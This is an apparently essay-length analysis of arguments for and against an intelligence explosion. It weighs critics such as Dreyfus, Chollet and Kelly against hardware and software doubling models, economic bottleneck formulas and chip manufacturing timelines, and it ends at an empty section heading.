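Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, evaluated Newell and Simon's early work in 1963. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls his surprise at how much AI researchers had taken from philosophers without realising it, including Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is calculation. He thought that later philosophers, especially Martin Heidegger, had already shown why this approach would fail.

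Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant. Whenever something changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts may have changed too, a difficulty known as the frame problem. When a teacher opens a window to cool a classroom, it never occurs to her that this might have altered the writing on the blackboard, but a program that reasons from stored facts needs some way to ignore that possibility and countless others.

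Minsky proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, that listed what normally matters in each. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would have to know which facts were relevant to recognising one, so it would need another description, and so on without end. A faster computer would get through more of these steps per second but would still never finish.

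In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, suggested that years of daily play with liquids and solids may teach children how typical cases behave and how to respond, without any theory of physics. If so, common sense isn't a store of facts, and researchers who tried to write down the rules behind it were looking for something that didn't exist.

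Early AI programs had solved puzzles and proved theorems, and in 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus's brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon, and *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* later used the same comparison. In 2012 Dreyfus made the same criticism of the singularity. He argued that limited early success doesn't show that an approach will reach its goal, and he saw no reason to think that AI was possible. He attributed the excitement partly to a longing for eternal life.

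The fallacy is real, but it applies mainly to one part of the hardware-doubling argument, the assumption that human-level machines will follow from the hardware trend. The trend itself is a long record, not a first step. Even for that assumption, the fallacy shows only that the early successes were weak evidence, not that human-level machines are out of reach. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already objected that failing to imagine an algorithm doesn't prove that none exists. Dreyfus's forecasts nevertheless turned out better than his opponents expected. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that computer scientists in 1965 should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be right.

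### Robots that used the world as their map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to avoid the frame problem by building robots that didn't rely on stored descriptions. Earlier robots built an internal model of a room, planned a route through it and then moved, so the model went out of date as soon as somebody shifted a chair. In "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued that a robot could use the world as its own model by constantly checking its sensors. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which connected sensors to movement fairly directly.

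One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans in ordinary offices while people walked around it. Its processors were slow even for the 1980s. One part of the program found a can and steered the robot up to it. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the part that had found the can. Herbert shows that a good fit between a machine and its surroundings can save a great deal of computation, which is another reason not to infer a machine's ability from its operations per second.

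Critics often read Brooks as rejecting all internal models. He denied this and said that a robot could have partial models of the world. A later historical study, which has the same title as his paper *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes the passage.

Dreyfus considered these robots an important advance, but he compared them to ants. The robots responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing, so they never had to cope with changes in what was relevant. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then planned a humanoid robot, Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and explore. By Dreyfus's account, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum, though Dennett blamed the failure on a shortage of graduate students. A machine can collect cans without a detailed inner model, but Brooks didn't show how the same approach could produce a machine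 that does research.

### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, used the idea that a mind fits its surroundings to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

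Chollet objects to picturing intelligence as a brain in a jar that engineers could improve without regard to its body or surroundings. He argues that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. In his view, expecting a better brain alone to produce more intelligence is like expecting a whole factory line to produce more because its conveyor belt runs faster.

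He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but considers it irrelevant, because most of those possible problems have no pattern in them and the real world does. He illustrates this with a rule devised in the eighteenth century for predicting coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

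(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A program that always answers "73%" is perfect for this coin but does badly on most others. The rule does almost as well after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, she soon predicts each one, while the rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. So Yudkowsky is clearly right that generality comes in degrees and that the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from having more of it than people do.

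The octopus example is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky expects that people at a control desk could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings but sees no proof that it needs much, and asks why three days shouldn't be enough rather than three decades. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. AlphaGo Zero shows how little human experience a machine may need, but Go was an unusually convenient case because its whole environment fitted inside the computer. How much experience other skills require is an empirical question.

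Chollet allows that machines can adapt. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that people evolved intelligence because their world keeps changing, whereas many insects can live by fixed programs. Each puzzle in his ARC-AGI-1 test requires the solver to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few coloured grids. In a 2025 remark on programmer Simon Willison's blog, he called it the most basic test possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new situations, and said that a system that passes has some fluid intelligence. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in December 2024.

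### Geniuses and libraries

Chollet also argues that if intelligence conferred great power by itself, people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world and solve its outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all much alike, and that Albert Einstein's wasn't a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast. Similarly, an observer of chimpanzees could have noted that the cleverest had never built a rocket and wrongly concluded that no human would walk on the Moon. The reply defeats Chollet's inference but doesn't establish what a much faster brain would achieve.

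Chollet argues more persuasively that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers and institutions rather than in brains. No individual could build a superhuman AI, so he expects that no single AI could build one better than itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish a person's intelligence, which has changed little, from what they call "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools.

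Yudkowsky answers that a machine could use those tools too, through a much faster connection than eyes and fingers. He also doubts that large groups of people combine their abilities well, and cites the chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Chollet's objection is weaker against the hardware-doubling argument than against a story about one isolated genius, because the argument starts with machines that can do everything human researchers do, including using libraries and software. What remains of his objection is the familiar condition that the tools have to keep up with the machines using them.

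### A thousand times the speed

Chollet writes that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who live in a virtual world and think a thousand times as fast as people. They have computers, but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, because the computers running their experiments would be no faster. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

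If Yudkowsky's guess of a fiftyfold gain is anywhere near right, it refutes the claim that brains don't matter. But a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold rise in speed would also mean that premise C, in which results rise in proportion to computing speed, can fail badly. The guess fits two cases equally well. In the first, the loss is spread evenly over the ten or so doublings that make up a thousandfold rise. Each doubling in the 1996 series would then shorten the wait for the next by about a third instead of a half, and the series would reach infinity after a little over six years instead of four. In the second, the loss comes from 2% of the work that never speeds up. Progress could then never exceed about 53 times its original rate, so the series would not reach infinity.

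Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Better robots help to make better robots, and investors reinvest their profits, but eventually another part of the system becomes a bottleneck. Science is his main example. He had argued in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* that science progresses linearly even though the number of researchers grows exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames how people organise it. He adds that world output has grown exponentially, which Chollet says complex systems can't do.

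World output refutes that claim, but its steady exponential growth doesn't support an explosion, since according to the hardware-doubling argument such growth will give way to something faster. Chollet's examples are also inconclusive, because they all depend on human workers who think no faster than before. The chip industry's record suggests that a system like this can grow steadily and still be capable of accelerating once machines do the research.

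### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Chollet allows that civilisation may one day build AI that surpasses any individual person. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny even this, and say that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a crow. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, and argue as follows:

- Engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
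- To do that, they need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
- Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one.

They conclude that human-level AI is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine. They argue that a singularity would be impossible too, because a machine at the start of the process would need human help, and only a machine with human-level intelligence could persuade people to help. They think Dreyfus was right but lacked the mathematical arguments to prove it.

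Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody can model such systems with today's mathematics. He contrasts this with the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians proved that no program can do this by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They cite leading physicists' opinions to rule out new mathematics, but calculus was invented even though our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined it.

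He also questions the need for a perfect model. In his terms, a machine *emulates* a person if it does something the same way the person does, and *simulates* the person if it gets the same results by any method. AI research mostly needs simulation. People act on very incomplete models of the world, and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take in everything. Similarly, a self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical proof that it will have none.

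Later developments support Rapaport on this. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond suitably in any conversation. Language models now converse about almost any subject, and their developers built them by training networks on text, without a predictive model of anybody's brain. The first step of the argument therefore looks wrong, even if brains are too complex to predict. The argument has more force against plans to copy a particular brain in software, where the details of that brain may matter.

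### Formal chips and informal skills

The success of neural networks, which learn from examples, supports Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules. But these networks run on chips that only change zeros and ones by formal rules, so they may still seem to be formal symbol manipulation.

Whether a neural network manipulates formal symbols depends on the level of description. A weather program also consists of additions and multiplications, but a meteorologist explains the storm it predicts by heat and pressure. Similarly, the rules of the chip don't explain why a network labels a picture as a horse, and the network has no hand-written rule about manes and hooves that would explain it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that some AI researchers confused these levels. Alan Turing had shown that a simple symbol-manipulating machine can compute anything computable, and these researchers concluded that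 logic could capture all intelligence. But the symbols in their programs stood for objects and facts, while the zeros and ones in Turing's machine don't have to stand for anything.

Dreyfus did not object to formal hardware as such. He thought that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, which ran on an ordinary digital computer, might be on the right track. The formality assumption is true of any AI at the level of the chip, where it places no obvious limit on what the machine can learn, but it is mostly false as an account of how today's leading systems solve problems. A critic can still say that the hardware-doubling argument reduces intelligence to formal operations, but only in a sense that Dreyfus could accept.

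Dreyfus's views on the body have fared less well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body that could get hurt. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that computers with detailed models of human bodies and brains had no chance of becoming a reality. Language models have neither such a body nor such detailed models, yet they cope with many of the problems of relevance he described. In one of his examples, a horse's allergy to goldenrod might matter to someone betting on a race. A language model can explain why without being given a rule about goldenrod. The knowledge it uses came from people with bodies, but it can use that knowledge without having a body. This is weaker evidence that a model could do work that depends on touch and movement, because people find those skills hard to put into words.

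### Practice inside and outside the computer

Robots can learn some of those skills in simulation, where practice runs as fast as the computer allows. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers by running about a hundred years of simulated practice in fifty hours. A year later it trained the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The formal symbol manipulation, working out which faces to turn, was easy enough for an ordinary algorithm. The network only had to learn to turn them, which took around 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand then succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the time on the hardest.

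Simulators also have to match the real world. In 2023 a racing drone from the University of Zurich, trained in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Its designers had to correct the simulator with measurements from real flights. Household work was still much harder for robots in 2025. The BEHAVIOR Challenge that year set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

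Robots can also improve by practicing in the real world. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had learned from their own attempts and from human corrections while doing jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work they completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. Such results count against the idea that physical skill requires a human body or a human childhood, but they also show that robots in 2025 were well short of a general ability to do what people do with their hands. A machine researcher could ask human technicians to handle the equipment, but the technicians would work no faster after each doubling.

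David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton predict more learning of this kind in their 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect AI systems to rely less and less on data from people, and to improve by acting in the world and observing the results (VentureBeat, *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). They agree with Chollet that intelligence depends on its surroundings, but they draw the opposite conclusion and see such agents as the way to superhuman intelligence (Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

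Their forecast builds on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a program that checks proofs. It needed an environment to learn from, but not a body. A faster computer speeds up both the proof checker and the learner. But an agent that learns by running a chip factory would gain experience only as fast as the factory works.

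## Experiments, factories and the pace of discovery

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, based his case against the singularity on this sort of waiting. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he accepts that people will probably build machines smarter than themselves, perhaps long before 2045, but he expects "not much" to happen the next day.

Kelly was responding to a scenario popular with believers in a singularity. In it, a new superhuman machine takes over the internet's spare computing power, learns to design artificial proteins within hours, and emails laboratories orders for them. Two days later the proteins arrive and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly says this confuses intelligence with work. He calls the mistake "thinkism", the idea that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes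 to solve it.

His main example is ageing. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Scientists have to get the rest from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because the processes in cells take that long. Similarly, physicists a thousand times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

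Experiments take time, which casts doubt on premise C of the hardware-doubling argument, the assumption that results rise in proportion to computing speed. The need for new data isn't a problem by itself, since machine researchers could run experiments or ask people to run them. Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and denies only that the results will be instant.

In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later post, he adds that intelligence also needs imagination and perseverance, which people could supply. This is less of a problem for the argument, which starts from machines with all the abilities of human researchers. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman also points to institutional delays in biomedicine, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant. A government could shorten that wait by changing its rules, but it can't shorten the time cells take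 to age.

### How a fixed delay changes the doublings

To put Kelly's point into the 1996 series, suppose that a fraction *f* of the first two-year doubling is waiting that never gets shorter, and that the rest is thinking, which speeds up with the computers. By the *n*th doubling, the researchers' speed has already doubled *n* − 1 times, so that doubling takes

2[*f* + (1 − *f*)/2^(*n*−1)] years

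The thinking time shrinks towards zero, but the waiting time stays at 2*f* years, which becomes the new doubling time.

| Share of waiting (*f*) | Time for ten doublings | Eventual doubling time | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 years | Zero | Infinite |
| 5% | 4.8 years | 5 weeks | 1,000-fold |
| 25% | 8.0 years | 6 months | 4-fold |
| 50% | 12.0 years | 1 year | 2-fold |
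| 100% | 20 years | 2 years | 1.4-fold |

Any fixed delay rules out a singularity in the strict sense, because computing speed then grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. But a short delay makes little difference to the early doublings. If waiting takes up 5% of the first doubling, it delays a thousandfold increase in speed by less than ten months. Kelly is therefore right that speed never becomes infinite, but whether he is right that people can relax depends on the size of *f*.

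The calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes each doubling needs no more experiments than the last. Chip research became about 14% harder with each doubling between 1971 and 2014. Suppose the thinking and the experiments both grow by 14% each time, and the experiments have to happen one after another. If waiting for experiments takes up 5% of the first doubling, the doubling time falls to about three and a half months at the seventh doubling and then rises, reaching more than a year by the twentieth. Growth eventually becomes slower than exponential, which is worse for the loop than anything Kelly suggested.

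### Weak links

Computer engineers know the limit set by a fixed delay as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that can't speed up, no hardware can make the whole program more than ten times as fast. Economists use a more general formula, in which extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking (*T*) and experiments (*E*) are equally important, research output (*Y*) is

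*Y* = (½*T*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*)

Suppose *T* and *E* both start at 1, so output is also 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. If σ were 1, however, output would be the square root of *T* × *E*, and a million times as much thinking would produce a thousand times the output. More thinking alone can increase output without limit only if σ is at least 1.

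Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median σ of about ½. The estimates come from differences in the people who worked on each project, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation.

He also applies this to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Suppose σ is ½ and a third of the budget goes on machines of all kinds. If the machines became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. The laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks no longer limit the pace of research, and another factor of 1.5 because the money saved on machines can go to the remaining work. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

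Those figures assume that human researchers still do all their present tasks. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of these tasks, research could go up to 4 times as fast. The limit would be 9 times if they took over half, and 225 times if they took over 90%. The share of tasks that machines can do therefore matters more than how well they do them. But even the 225-fold limit assumes that the laboratory's equipment also becomes infinitely productive.

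The economist Benjamin Jones says that inverting a large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

These examples show that a huge improvement in one task may achieve little, but they don't show how slow research would be once machines did all the thinking, including choosing hypotheses. After computers took over the arithmetic in economics, much of what held the field back was slow human work that, according to the hardware-doubling argument, machines would take over next. The relevant bottlenecks are the ones that would remain after that.

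*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) considers that case by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. In its model, an AI that improves itself can become infinitely intelligent in a finite time, but if physical tasks are essential, output needn't become infinite. Growth then depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". For example, computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits their efficiency.

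Aghion and colleagues also show when this objection would fail. Output explodes along with intelligence if greater intelligence keeps raising productivity at physical tasks, but not if that productivity has a ceiling. Whether it does depends on how far better engineering can speed up physical work, which can't be determined from the model.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks "weak links", because total output can't exceed what the scarcest essential task allows. If some tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

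(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if σ is ½, infinitely productive software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and suppose that a third of the economy is cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer. Making all of that work infinitely productive would then raise output by less than a fifth.

Their model can still produce an explosion. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. Weak links delay the explosion by decades in this version but don't prevent it. Coey thinks disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026).

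But figures for the whole economy can't establish what would happen to computers. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks are important and could hold back economic growth, but making a faster chip doesn't require them. The hardware loop depends only on the weak links in the chip industry and its suppliers.

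### Ways to wait less

*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments. Researchers could make each experiment faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose them better.

Running many experiments at once is already routine in drug research. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each. If each test takes a week, it could test a million compounds in about twelve and a half years, and enough machines could do it in a week. But extra machines don't save time when each test depends on the result of the last.

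Smaller experiments can also be quicker. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the top of the tower takes more than three seconds, while a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds. This helps only if the small version behaves like the large one. A chip maker has to process a whole wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes chips, to find out whether a process works evenly across it.

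The idea that a better mind needs fewer experiments is more promising. *Think Twice* suggests that such a mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would learn from a thousand. As evidence that people underestimate how much a little data can reveal, it cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels. But those participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. The study shows how much a few observations can reveal to someone with the right knowledge, so it offers less support for the idea in research on a material that nobody has made.

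*AI in Science* makes a similar distinction. It describes AI as a better way of searching through many combinations, and contrasts biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where surprising results are scarce. It treats human judgement as essential where data are sparse, but the hardware-doubling argument assumes that machines will eventually have that judgement too.

Choosing experiments better would speed up the loop considerably. If waiting took up 25% of the first doubling, but the researchers needed only a tenth as many experiments, the first ten doublings would take 3.5 years instead of 8. Fast minds would also have plenty of time to choose, since a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours would experience more than 300 years during a four-month wait. It might well prepare a more ambitious next step than a human team could, and each wait could then bring more than one doubling.

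Simulation can eliminate some waits. Kelly is right that scientists have to check a model against the world, but they can then use it many times. Engineers don't build a trial bridge for every river, because they know how steel and concrete behave. Simulation saves the most time on new designs based on familiar physics and the least on new physics, where the model is in doubt.

Better equipment affects the calculation even more. Suppose again that 25% of the first doubling is waiting, but that each doubling also lets the researchers shorten the waits by 10%. The waits then add up to five years and the thinking to three, so computing speed becomes infinite after eight years. Kelly can rule out a singularity only if the waits eventually stop getting shorter, however long they are today. Physics surely sets some minimum, since atoms take time to move and heat takes time to escape. But if the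 waits could shrink to a tenth of their present length before reaching it, computing speed would eventually double every 18 days.

### From a design to a working chip

Chip design is the part of hardware research closest to formal symbol manipulation. The design is a set of files, which engineers test with programs that simulate and check the circuit. According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, AI is cutting chip design from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to bring their Jalapeño chip to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory.

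AI had already made smaller contributions. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves computer code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's own AI chips. By 2026 the main makers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, were offering agents for much larger parts of the design work. Synopsys planned to make seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Downing found in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that all these agents still relied on older design tools to check their work.

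In November 2026 a startup went further and had AI agents design a whole processor architecture, called Frostbite. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions in their original order. On 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83. These gains are large, but they are relative to a simple processor rather than the best AI chips, and the tests took place before anyone had made the chip.

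Even a perfect chip design takes months to manufacture. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, in which machines deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another. A wafer usually spends three to four months in the factory, and packaging and testing add more time. If engineers find a serious fault in the first chips, they may have to correct the design and manufacture it again.

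If design takes 21 months, the middle of Huxiu's range, and the first working chips arrive four months later, manufacturing takes 16% of the 25-month cycle. If AI cuts design to nine months, manufacturing's share rises to 31%. Even if design took no time, the company could finish only three cycles a year, about six times as many as before. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes a product that is supposed to reduce design from months to days. If it works as promised, manufacturing will take up nearly all of the cycle, and faster design will barely shorten it further.

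Faster chip design doesn't necessarily mean faster hardware doublings, because many past gains came from new manufacturing processes that made transistors smaller. A reader commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion* argued that the real difficulty lay in making smaller circuits work reliably, and that once they did, a company could probably get a faster chip by reusing its old design. AI can now redesign the circuit much more quickly, but that doesn't solve the manufacturing problem.

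Engineers develop a new process by making test wafers, measuring them, changing the recipe and trying again. Leading manufacturers have recently taken two to three years to move from one process generation to the next. If a wafer takes three months to go through the whole factory, engineers have time for only about ten full runs in sequence. They save time by testing many variations at once and by running wafers through only the steps they want to study. Machine researchers could plan those tests better, but they would still have to wait for the factory to produce much of the information they needed. Y. J. Mii, a co-chief operating officer of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in September 2026 that there are no ready-made answers for advanced processes (Chen, 2026, *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO*).

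A company that wants many more chips also needs more factories. In October 2026, TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is 14 to 20 months after the announcement, for a process TSMC has used commercially since 2022. TSMC is also converting some of its older 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre production (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026).

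A newcomer would take much longer than TSMC. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas to take five to ten years. Physical steps such as setting concrete don't take that much longer in Texas, so much of the difference presumably comes from experience, suppliers and trained staff. Machines with TSMC's level of knowledge might remove a good part of it. The months that TSMC itself needs are better evidence of how hard it is to speed up factory building, though they also include a lot of human labour that faster robots might do.

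### Three loops with different delays

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion comes from better software alone. In an AI-technology explosion, better chip technology contributes too, and in a full-stack explosion, AI also takes over chip production. The figures in this section suggest the following delays.

| Loop | What each round requires | Approximate length of a round today |
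|---|---|---|
| Software | Testing an idea and training a model | Days to months |
| Chip technology, existing process | Designing a chip and making the first examples | About a year with AI, formerly about two |
| Chip technology, new process | Many rounds of test wafers | Two to three years |
| Chip production | Building and equipping a factory | One and a half years for TSMC, perhaps ten for a newcomer |

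The length of a round determines how often results can feed back into the next one, not how much each round achieves. If factories take 18 months to build and each round doubles chip output, output grows 1.6-fold a year. If robots could build enough factories at once to multiply output tenfold in each round, it would grow 4.6-fold a year, even though each factory would still take 18 months to build. Forethought accordingly expects explosions that involve hardware to start more gradually, but thinks they could still become very fast.

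A tenfold expansion would also require ten times as much lithography equipment, specialised chemicals, electricity and packaging capacity. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) already lists packaging, which joins finished chips to one another and to memory, as a separate bottleneck. For a full-stack explosion, AI and robots would have to speed up this whole network of suppliers, because the slowest could hold back the rest.

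The loops also differ in how quickly an improvement spreads. A better chip design doesn't improve chips already installed, though this matters less while production is growing fast. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end total came from chips sold that year. Even at that rate, a new design needs many months to reach most of the machine researchers. A better algorithm, by contrast, can run on existing chips as soon as its developers have tested it.

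## Can software improve itself without more hardware?

People who expect an intelligence explosion now often expect it to begin with software, because developers can change a program within days and copy it to chips they already have. In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to build and train AI systems while the stock of chips stays fixed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics.

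Software for AI has also improved faster than chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure software progress by efficiency, meaning how little computing power a program needs for a given result. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to the same standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For training language models, it doubled about every 8 months, though the figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of a given ability has halved roughly every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because chips became cheaper too. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every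 1.7 years.

Not all software improves this fast. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of all kinds of algorithms, in which nearly half the families had hardly become more efficient in decades. But measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, which they think have mattered more than doing the old things with less computation.

### Research returns for software

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once a laboratory has finished training, the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under a common rule, a laboratory with 100 times as much computing power should make its model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the laboratory can run ten times as many copies as before.

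Eth and Davidson expect this workforce to number in the millions by the time AI can do all of AI research. But the first such systems may think slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Eth and Davidson guess that with so many researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. Whether each doubling then takes less time than the last depends on research returns, *r*, which they estimate by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. Algorithms in general became about 28% more efficient per year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This makes *r* roughly 4, a figure they advise readers to treat with great caution. For computer vision they estimate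 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for gains that efficiency doesn't measure, they put their best guess for AI software between 1 and 4.

The table shows what various values would mean if the first doubling took a month, AI did all the research, and twice as many researchers always made progress twice as fast.

| Research returns (*r*) | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
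|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 85 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months | Never |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 22 days | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 18 days | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

The range for computer vision includes values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from the historical data whether the loop would accelerate. Even a loop that slows down could produce large, fast gains for a while. If *r* were 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, but the first ten would take only about two years and make the software a thousand times as efficient.

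Returns to software research must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit lies just above human ability. They expect training the first AI that can replace researchers to take far more computation than a human brain has used by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

### Experiments on the same chips

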